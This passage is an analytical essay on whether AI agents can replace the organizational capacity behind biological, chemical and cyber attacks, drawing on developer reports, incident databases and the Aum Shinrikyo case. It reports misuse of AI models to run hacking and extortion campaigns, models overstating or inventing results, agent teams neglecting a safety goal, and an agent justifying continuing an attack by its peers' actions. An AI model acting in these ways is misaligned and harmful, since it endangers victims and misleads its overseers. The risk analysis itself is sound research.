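Brent and McKelvey's approach is weakest on communal tacit knowledge, the kind a working team shares. They could answer that someone working alone has no team to share knowledge with, which is true if one person can do the whole job.

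Karnofsky describes an experiment that would help settle this. One group of novices would attempt laboratory tasks with help by online chat from a human expert, who stands in for a future model, and another group would attempt them without that help. If novices failed even with a first-rate virologist answering their questions and looking at their photographs, a model that only gives advice could not help them much either. If they succeeded, the barrier would be expertise that people can pass on in writing, and a sufficiently capable model could supply it. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that people were already running similar experiments but could not share the details.

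### Levels and changes

Even if limited organizational capacity is the main reason mass-casualty attacks are so rare, better models could still raise the risk. If that barrier stays constant, any change in risk has to come from something else, and models improve every few months.

In the hypothetical four-stage attack, raising the probability of success at the knowledge stage from 0.2 to 0.8 quadrupled the attack's overall chance of success, although coordination and secrecy did not improve. An analyst could still have correctly blamed most failures on poor execution or coordination. Amodei reports changes of roughly this size, with Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggesting that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

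He complains that sceptics keep retreating to new objections. In 2023 they said models offered nothing beyond Google, and when that stopped being true they said models couldn't help with a whole project from start to finish. The complaint has some merit. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack over internet access alone, and that conclusion dated quickly. The paper also argued, in a point that has held up better, that access to information is only one step in an attack and that nobody had shown how much improving that step raises the overall risk.

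The other constraints on misuse may also loosen. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, addresses the objection that supplies and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. It argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those limits, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowledge of a more dangerous agent makes a successful attack worse even if it doesn't make success more likely.

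But by the same arithmetic, once the knowledge stage reaches 0.8, even perfect knowledge can multiply the overall chance by at most 1.25. The latest Claude models score similarly on the virology test, which may mean that this kind of help is levelling off or that the models are near the top of what the test can measure. The argument fails if the weakest stage decides the outcome.

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which she said makes it hard to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier. The small number also weakens an argument for the organizational view, which is that attacks have not visibly become more common even as biological weapons have become easier to create. Amodei accepts that advances in molecular biology have already made them significantly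 easier to create, especially by making materials available. The lack of a visible rise in attacks is what one would expect if something else were holding people back, but with so few cases, the risk could double without anyone noticing.

### What the developers now conclude

Developers' judgements have changed along with the models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Google had experts try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, because their answers were too agreeable, left out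 detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this a conservative judgement, because it is hard to be sure whether a model can give that much help. It rates the remaining risk of catastrophe, with safeguards in place, as low but not negligible. The next version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps strong biology safeguards for ordinary users, but biomedical research organizations can apply for a version with looser ones.

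Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it. The model rarely came up with new ideas, produced overoptimistic plans and offered estimates that turned out to be guesses, some of them wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model readily produced a better plan when challenged, but users who didn't know enough to challenge it carried its errors forward.

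That finding supports the view that organizational capacity is the bottleneck. A model whose mistakes only experts can catch is a poor substitute for an expert, and a group with several knowledgeable members who check one another's work will get much more out of it than someone working alone.

The evidence behind the decision is fairly thin. Anthropic says its automated tests are not enough to determine the risk, so the decision depends heavily on the opinions of small panels. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to use more human testers and commission independent risk assessments.

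### Help for people who are already skilled

Most of the debate is about novices, but several of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worry more about sophisticated attackers. Skilled users know what to ask, notice wrong answers and may need help with only one or two steps. They can therefore benefit from a model well before novices can, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. States and established research teams also have staff, money and premises already, so organizational capacity need not limit them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists helping a moderately resourced state programme and advising a non-expert as separate danger signs.

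There is some evidence that models help skilled people. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In a test of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic also reports an exercise that gave teams of biologists and AI specialists 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists instead. The teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without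 the model.

The exercise suggests that a model can make up for a missing specialist in an otherwise competent team. This matters because recruiting specialists is one of the hardest tasks for a secret programme. But the teams were small, they produced only a plan, and each had both a trained biologist and someone who knew how to get good results from a model. Anthropic notes that getting the most out of models is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers with long experience of them.

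Some skilled users with institutional backing already seek advanced help from models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that some of the users were state-backed research groups. Much legitimate biology could also support a weapon, so these cases are better evidence of who seeks advanced help than of what they meant to do with it.

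Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests the reply that an organization can be large without being good. In the Soviet programme, a model might have replaced a missing specialist, but it would not have made frightened staff report bad results honestly.

The two sides are close, though, on who stands to gain. Her view also implies that AI should matter most to trained scientists with decent management. Model capability may well be the bottleneck for such a group, because it already meets the other requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about disturbed loners, which depends on models helping people who have neither training nor colleagues. Whether a loner can do without colleagues depends partly on how much of the colleagues' work a model can take over. Anthropic's expert reviewers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at logistics and operational planning, which people have usually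 needed an organization for.

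## The case that AI can do the work of an organization

People form groups partly because one person can't do everything. A project that needs a chemist, an engineer and a bookkeeper has usually needed several people, and someone had to find, pay, teach and trust them. The third view in the debate is that AI agents can take over much of this work, so that one person or a handful could do what used to take a group. People who hold this view can accept that poor organization held back the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, but they claim that attackers will soon be able to rent AI agents to do work that once required organizing people.

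This argument goes further than the one about expert advice, because someone with an expert adviser still has to do all the work, while an agent carries out tasks itself and can pass some of them to other agents. Kempkey and colleagues explain that AI appeals to attackers because it gives them guidance that adapts to the user, which once required another person, while they keep the security of working alone. They also suggest that AI could shorten the decades of training, supply and funding it takes to build up a proxy force. This is the claim about terrorism in which they have the least confidence, because AI has not yet enabled any coordination between groups that was previously infeasible.

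### The functions of a group

Zhang cites research linking the size and connectedness of armed organizations to their lethality, and concludes that a group's organization limits what it can attempt. AI agents raise that limit only if they can do what extra members would have done, and they are much better at some of those functions than at others.

Agents already divide labour well, at least when the work is done on a computer. A lead agent splits a job into parts and gives each to another copy of the model, and it can start ten more copies without recruiting anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that routinely worked this way. The group pursued several lines of work at once, including breaking into systems, developing malware and searching for flaws in security products.

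Agents also keep records. The same group's system saved target lists, standing instructions and the state of each operation, so a new session could resume where the last one stopped. On Zhang's scale, parallel lines of work and a memory that outlasts individual members are characteristic of institutions with a hundred or more people. Anthropic doesn't give the group's size, but two of its operators were undergraduates. Still, files preserve only what someone has put into words, and the Soviet institute that failed to reproduce an anthrax weapon had 400 pages of documentation to work from.

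Agents can only partly handle planning. Even Mythos 5.1, which is strong in logistics, produced overoptimistic plans. How much this matters depends on how far a mistake sets the work back. An agent that picks the wrong way into a computer network may lose only a few minutes before trying another, while a bad laboratory plan can waste months and materials that are hard to replace.

AI can make some training unnecessary. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who hold remote engineering jobs at foreign technology companies to earn money for the regime. These operatives used to need extensive technical training, but the ones Anthropic observed seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. The model replaced almost all of the training, but for a job done entirely at a computer, and the operatives would lose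 the ability if they lost access to the model.

Agents check one another's work reliably only when a computer can run the test. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard, agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and kept rebuilding it until it was no longer detected. Agents cannot check work this quickly when the test takes a month in a laboratory, or when nobody knows in advance what a correct result looks like.

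Part of coordinating people is office work, which AI can do. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to help run a propaganda operation through a local radio station. According to a report by Anthropic, Claude wrote job descriptions, contracts that demanded political loyalty, a system for scoring articles and a dismissal procedure, and it recommended which employees to fire. But the operation still had employees and a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded in 2017. Although AI could produce articles, most of the influence campaigns in the report attracted little or no real audience, and the widest reach came through state media.

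The remaining functions need physical work, premises or trust. An agent can't handle a flask or reassure a supplier who wants to deal with someone he knows, but it may be able to hire people who can. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could soon plan a crime and recruit people with the skills to carry out parts of it, like the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan.

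Hiring strangers could work for errands but is a poor way to do difficult technical work. A worker who doesn't know what the work is for would be even less likely than the Soviet programme's isolated specialists to notice that something had gone wrong, and each person hired could also become a witness.

### Fewer people, fewer leaks

Replacing people with agents would help an attacker even if the agents worked no better, because every member of a secret project might talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member has a 5 percent chance of exposing the project, independently of the others. A group of 20 would stay hidden with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and a group of three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The smaller group also has less reason to split into cells, which protect a secret but weaken the leader's control.

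However, anyone who runs agents on an AI company's servers may be exposed by that company. Anthropic knows about the cases in its reports because it can see how people use its models. In the invented example, three people with agents are less likely to be exposed than 20 people without them, unless the company has more than about a 58 percent chance of catching them. (At that point 0.86 × 0.42 is about 0.36.) Nobody outside the companies can estimate the real chance, since the public record includes only users who were caught. An attacker can avoid the company by running an open-weight model on private hardware, but that model would be somewhat weaker.

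Agents may also be easier for the victim to notice. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's finding that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. That may be acceptable to a criminal who wants to steal data and leave, but it would be a serious fault in a project that has to stay hidden for a year.

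### What one person can supervise

Lawful work gives the clearest evidence of how much more one person can now do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the translation in 11 days.

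That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone can read carefully, so the supervisor has to rely mainly on automated tests. Translation is unusually well suited to this arrangement because the old program shows what the new one should do. Sumner had also created Bun and knew it well. The example shows that an expert with a well-defined task can now do without a team of programmers, but a newcomer with a vague goal might not get nearly as far.

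Teams of agents also have their own organizational faults. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, in which every agent used the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a limit on average cost, but no program could meet both.

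With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the average gap across the models, though they explained the gap in the news task less well. Group chats and peer review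 among the agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it.

The experiment doesn't show that teams do worse work overall, because safety and cost conflicted, and a team that caught fewer patients usually did better on cost. An attacker doesn't want safety anyway. Agents that attend only to their own parts might even be more willing to contribute to something harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

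But an attack, like a hospital program, can fail if nobody tests the whole product. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same fault in weapons programmes, where the stages did not fit together. The fault is easier to fix in a team of AI agents. Reorganizing Soviet institutes would have required a political struggle, while someone who runs a team of agents can appoint a new leader by editing a few sentences, provided they recognize what has gone wrong.

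### Why states struggle to build cyber forces

Cyberattacks are the best available test of the substitution argument because they need little physical work. If agents can replace an organization anywhere, they should be able to do it here.

The case starts from how much organization such attacks needed before. Many countries say they have military cyber forces, but few carry out operations. In *No shortcuts*, a review of security researcher Max Smeets's book of the same name, Nakayama (2023) lists North Korea, Iran, China, Russia and the United States among those that do. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) summarizes the book's explanation of why so few do under five headings: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organizational structure. An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to get into a system or take control of it.

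Smeets considers people the most important part of a cyber force. It needs programmers and operators, but also linguists, analysts who understand the target's country, strategists, lawyers, and staff who open accounts and buy equipment. Exploits matter less than the public thinks, because an attacker who knows the target well can often get in through a publicly known flaw. Infrastructure means everything an operation runs on, including servers, databases of possible targets, and practice networks for training and testing. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 American election.

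Agents can now do much of the work on this list. They translate text, write and repair tools, set up servers and analyse stolen files. The Chinese-speaking group's agents also searched for software flaws around the clock, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment that were unknown to its makers.

Some of the items on the list never applied to criminals. States employ lawyers because they have to obey the law, and Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* adds that some cyber commands are not allowed to operate in peacetime, which makes it hard to train and keep good people. A lone criminal has neither constraint, with or without AI. Judging by the difficulties of cyber commands therefore overstates how much organization an attacker needs, and an individual who outperforms a small country's cyber command may not be doing all of its work.

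Smeets also points out that a flawless operation can achieve nothing. The United States could wipe an Iranian oil company's data without changing Iranian foreign policy. People still have to decide what an attack is for, and agents have not made that decision much easier.

### The first cases, in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from organizations and extort them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. The criminal supplied a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude did much of the hacking, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000, and wrote the demands.

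The difficulty of making sense of stolen data used to limit extortion. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets says that criminals who stole gigabytes of files from a foreign company could not tell what they had, especially if they didn't know the language. He worries more about criminals using AI to analyze such files than about any other use of AI, although he says hard evidence is still lacking.

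Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The case makes that plausible but doesn't establish it. Anthropic counts victims and demands but doesn't say how many victims paid, and it doesn't compare the results with what the same person could have done without AI. Skilled individuals were breaking into many organizations long before language models existed.

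The second case involved a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 targets, a handful of which the group breached. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided what to take. In one sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

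Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. Managers in the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had much the same problem with frightened staff.

This case is better evidence that AI can add to an organization's capacity than that it can replace an organization. The group was well funded and professionally run before it used Claude, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions succeeded. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Claude's share of the effort, and it doesn't show how important the decisions left to people were. If those decisions need experience, a novice with the same agents could do most of the work and still fail.

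### The cases of 2026

Reports of such attacks have multiplied. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or may credibly have done so. Its compilers consider the use of AI confirmed in only about half of them. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Part of the increase may come from closer attention, since the database includes only attacks that someone noticed and published. But the share of cases in which AI carried out some of the attack rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026, and more reporting alone would not obviously raise that share.

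The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which saw the work from the attackers' side. It sees only what people do with Claude, so any of these operations may have had helpers or tools that it missed.

| Who acted | People | What agents did | What people did | Results and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking political hacktivist | One | Explored targets, reviewed code, helped build tools | Chose targets and set tasks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
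| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Several, working separately | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set goals and made extortion demands | Thousands of downstream victims; one operator left his own systems exposed |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Several, including two students | Searched for software flaws, explored networks, collected documents | Built the system and joined in the break-ins | About 50 targets; hands-on work only against victims in China |
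| Russian espionage group | At least one operator | Built and repaired tools, ran much of each operation | Made each targeting decision, refined the instructions | More than 20 targets; mail stolen from at least eight organizations |
| Russian-speaking criminal | One | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Set the targets and the scope | Never got the unreleased Claude model he wanted |

The hacktivist is the strongest case for AI substituting for an organization. Using AI access stolen from paying customers, this person targeted European political parties, media and think tanks for a month and took private data, including donor and member records. The campaign also produced a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement, drawing on tens of millions of records from these and earlier thefts. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform. A few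 years ago, that would have been a substantial project for a team of programmers, even without the break-ins.

In November 2026 Google described an attack with even less human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system exploited software flaws without human input, although the software's makers had already published fixes. This fits Smeets's point that known flaws are often enough. It also means the system succeeded against organizations that had not updated their software, which are easier targets than well-defended ones.

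In its own cases, Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had found. Agents could in principle take over some of this, but an attacker has good reason to keep it, because a wrong choice of target can bring in the police and send the attacker to prison.

Researchers disagree about how much skill the human needs. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied logs that attackers had left behind and found that existing skill largely determines what they get from AI. One person with little understanding of programming obtained a working attack tool but struggled to fix or improve it. Another, who knew a lot about bulk email but little about software, built a large mailing system with AI, though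 much of the recorded work was the AI fixing faults that its own earlier changes had introduced. Skilled attackers built systems that went beyond what Talos had thought possible.

These findings are compatible if AI has made both novices and experts more capable. Several people in Anthropic's cases also had more technical background than it first seems. The two undergraduates were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Agents may have replaced the colleagues such a person would have needed, but the work still depended on the person's own training.

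### From networks to physical damage

Most of these attacks stole information. Causing physical harm through a computer is much harder, and organization becomes important again. An attacker who wants to damage a power station, for example, has to understand the machinery as well as the software that controls it.

The best-known success is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets says the attackers rebuilt part of the Iranian plant with real centrifuges that had belonged to Libya, so that they could test the code repeatedly. That required nuclear specialists and a building for the machines. Smeets also says a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped gather information about the site. A model might now supply some of the engineering knowledge, but it could not supply the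 centrifuges or the agent.

Recent attacks have come closer to physical systems without showing that attackers can control them. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five attacks using AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. But breaking into an operator's computers can mean anything from reading its email to controlling its equipment. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) describes a single attacker who also collected data from organizations in three countries. Stealing dispatch records is a serious invasion of privacy, but it does not show that the attacker could stop ambulances. Anthropic reports but does not confirm the ShinyHunters affiliates' claim that, at an energy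 company, they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes.

However, an attacker doesn't always have to reach the machinery to stop it. The criminals who attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 disrupted its billing but never got into the systems that run the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it could not bill customers and partly to keep the malware from spreading. An individual with AI agents could plausibly cause a similar disruption. Deliberately destroying equipment is harder, and even Sandworm, a Russian military unit, improved its attacks on Ukraine's power grid gradually as it gained experience there.

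Weapons work is even less like these cases. In a computer network, an agent can try something, see the result within seconds and try again with almost no effort. That quick feedback may explain much of agents' success in cyberattacks, and laboratory work doesn't provide it.

### Whether established groups still do the most damage

People who see organization as the bottleneck can reply that established groups still carry out the most damaging operations, and much of the 2026 record supports this. In Anthropic's report, the Russian espionage group spied on Ukrainian officials and drone makers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, which was already known for large thefts, took over a terabyte of data from one technology company and reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records. The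 hacktivist's campaign was remarkable for one person but did less harm.

Anthropic warns that more autonomous operations are not necessarily more severe. Agents make an operation faster and cheaper, but several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also questions whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk they pose.

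Established groups may lead because they are better organized, or because they have more experienced people, more money and more attempts. Their operations may also be better documented, since groups attract more investigation. The record isn't enough to separate these explanations, and only some of them support the view that organization is the bottleneck.

Capabilities obtained from outside have also made some cyberattacks unusually damaging. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive attacks so far, spread widely in 2017 with the help of an exploit leaked from American intelligence. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets agrees that the damage would probably have been limited without the leak. These cases show that a better tool can sharply increase what an existing organization can do, though not that an individual could have done the same, since states carried out both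 attacks.

Established groups can use agents too, so they may stay ahead of individuals indefinitely. But if one person can now do what took a team a few years ago, more people can cause harm on that scale, even if the largest attacks still come from groups.

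## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* identifies only two known non-state attempts to make and release a biological weapon meant to be inhaled. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and a great deal of money, made one attempt in the early 1990s, which apparently harmed nobody. The other was the 2001 mailing of anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that one man had acted alone.

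The two cases are weak evidence that organization hardly matters, even though the organization failed and the individual succeeded. The cult left its weapons work to a few people, some of whom had the wrong training, and the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters worked in an army laboratory.

### The cult and its scientists

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that a nearly blind acupuncturist, later known as Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in 1984. According to Bleek, it had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Asahara taught that the world was about to end. In 1990 he and his senior followers ran for parliament in a campaign that cost about $7 million. He got 1,783 votes out of some 500,000, and the defeat hardened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving. By then his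 inner circle had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who opposed the cult, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

The fullest account of the weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), the second edition of a 2011 study. Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team conducted 25 interviews with former members between 2008 and 2012, many of them with prisoners on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and prohibited recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, declined to take part, so the account of his failures comes largely from his colleagues, one of whom had been his rival.

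Several leaders had good degrees. Hideo Murai, who directed much of the weapons work, had studied physics and done research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor who joined the cult full-time about a year after qualifying. Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, but his programme used bacteria.

### Five years of attempts

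The cult first tried botulinum toxin, a poison made by certain bacteria, in 1990. Endo looked for the bacterium in the soil of northern Japan, probably because the police could have traced an order from a scientific collection. His team brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid in about 50 batches, and members sprayed it from trucks at targets that included parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill or even noticed. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

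In October 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not resume the biological programme until 1992. Endo then began working on anthrax, but he had a harmless strain used to vaccinate livestock. His colleagues knew this and believed he could turn it into a deadly one. Later genetic tests on a sample of what the cult sprayed indicate that he had not. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed the anthrax from a building in Tokyo and then from trucks. Neighbours complained about the smell, but again nobody seems to have been harmed.

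The chemical programme did much better. In 1993 Tsuchiya made 10 to 20 grams of sarin, a nerve agent, within about a month of setting up his equipment, working mainly from published literature. Murai then asked him for about 70 tonnes. The cult built a factory that cost an estimated $30 million and employed about 100 members, but it leaked and never produced finished sarin. (Danzig and his team thought in 2011 that it had produced a little, but corrected this in their second edition.) All the sarin the cult used came from laboratories.

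In June 1994 members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, trying to kill judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit involving the cult. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight people and injured about 200. On 1 January 1995 the press reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near the cult's headquarters, and the leaders ordered the destruction of their stock of about 20 litres.

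In March the leaders learned that the police were about to raid them. They had a new batch made in a hurry, about half as pure as the one at Matsumoto, and on 20 March five members released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people. The official count of the injured exceeds 6,000, though Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical injuries. They also think the attack would have killed more people if the cult had not destroyed its purer stock.

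### Bad management or missing knowledge

Plenty of evidence supports blaming the organization. Endo owed his high rank largely to religious devotion and fundraising, and that rank kept his programme going through repeated failures. Tsuchiya, the most capable of the scientists, had little authority. When he protested in 1994 that his superiors had chosen an inferior method for one step of the work, he was severely scolded. Another member warned Murai that the first truck built to spread sarin would catch fire. Murai told him to build it anyway, and it caught fire during an attack.

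Asahara's priorities changed without explanation, and Nakagawa told his interviewers that everything the group did depended on Asahara's mood. The leaders talked about plasma weapons, looked for uranium in Australia and, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, went to Congo to look for the Ebola virus. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the launch of the Center for a New American Security's study, reports that they also exaggerated their progress to please him. All of this fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that fear and secrecy keep a group from learning.

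Secrecy also made the weapons group far smaller than the cult. According to Bleek, only about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Others helped, often without knowing what they were working on. The leaders chose people they trusted and hoped those people could do the work. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and they had no independent expert to ask. So the people who failed at biology were a handful of members funded by an organization of 10,000.

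Aum learned from some of its failures, although critics often say it learned nothing. After the fire, members built a much better truck, which they used at Matsumoto. They redesigned the vessels they grew bacteria in, and Asahara gradually shifted his attention from biology to chemistry, where the cult was getting results. Danzig and colleagues were struck by this persistence. Nakagawa believed the cult would have mass-produced sarin within a few years.

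Others attribute the failure to missing knowledge. RAND (2024) blames a lack of understanding of the bacterium. In a 2023 Vox essay, reposted by Giving Compass, Jonas Sandbrink suggests that Aum may have misunderstood something basic about what it was spraying in 1990, and that ChatGPT might have corrected the mistake. He acknowledges that the attacks also failed for other reasons.

Danzig's team gives several reasons why chemistry was easier for the cult than biology. A trained chemist can get a long way with published literature, while growing bacteria takes practice, which they compare to learning a sport or a foreign language. Chemical ingredients were easier to buy, and the engineering skills were more common. A chemist can also test a product within an hour, but the cult never found out for certain what was wrong with its biological products.

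Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes is more useful than looking at the cult as a whole, because both had the same leader, sources of money and fear of the police. Bad management common to both cannot explain why the chemical programme killed people and the biological one did not. The more likely explanations are that Tsuchiya was better at chemistry than Endo was at biology, and that the chemical work left more room for error. But bad management may well explain why the chemical programme fell so far short of what Asahara wanted. The factory failed even though the cult had a capable chemist, partly because the leaders rushed its construction.

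The comparison is imperfect because almost anyone in the cult could overrule Tsuchiya, while nobody of lower rank could easily challenge Endo. If the cult had ranked its scientists by skill, Endo might have lost his programme after the first year.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes more broadly that if such a rich and determined group failed, mass killing with biological weapons must be much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek partly disagrees. He thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. He also thinks the cult had several separate problems, and that if it had solved one, the next would probably have stopped it. In the four-stage example, this means several probabilities were close to zero, so raising one would still have left the chance of success very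 low.

### Which failures a model could have repaired

We can mostly only guess what would have happened if Aum had been able to consult one of the best models of late 2026 and the model had never refused. For a few failures, though, former members describe good advice that the leaders ignored, or a cause that had little to do with advice.

| Failure | Why it happened | Whether a model would have repaired it | Basis for the answer |
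|---|---|---|---|
| Endo looked for his first bacterium in soil | Fear of leaving a trail, and a habit of doing everything in-house | It could have explained the drawbacks, but not supplied a sample | Conjecture |
| A virologist ran the work on bacteria | Leaders valued rank and trust above skill | It could have taught him facts, but he would still have needed practice | Conjecture |
| The anthrax strain was harmless | Colleagues believed Endo could change it | It might have exposed the plan as unrealistic; nobody knows whether it could have made the plan work | Conjecture |
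| The cult mass-produced anthrax before confirming that it was dangerous | Leaders repeated what they had done with botulinum | Doubtful, since they had already seen this approach fail | Partly documented |
| Home-made sprayers kept breaking | Asahara would not wait two months for a commercial one | It might have improved the design | Conjecture |
| The first sarin truck caught fire | Murai overruled a colleague who had predicted it | Probably not | Well documented |
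| The sarin factory never worked | Inexperienced managers, haste and faulty welding | Possibly, with better planning and engineering advice | Conjecture |
| The sarin used in Tokyo was impure | The cult had destroyed its stock and expected a raid | Probably not, since time was so short | Well documented |

The factory is probably the best example of a failure that AI could have fixed. Nakagawa thought its managers did not know how to run such a large project and tried to scale up a laboratory process without changing it. The cult tried and failed to hire a Russian chemical engineer with relevant experience. A model might have supplied the missing expertise, as one seems to have done for the teams without a plant disease specialist in Anthropic's crop exercise. But it could not have done the welding, and Asahara, who wanted two tonnes of sarin a day, would not have welcomed advice to build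 slowly.

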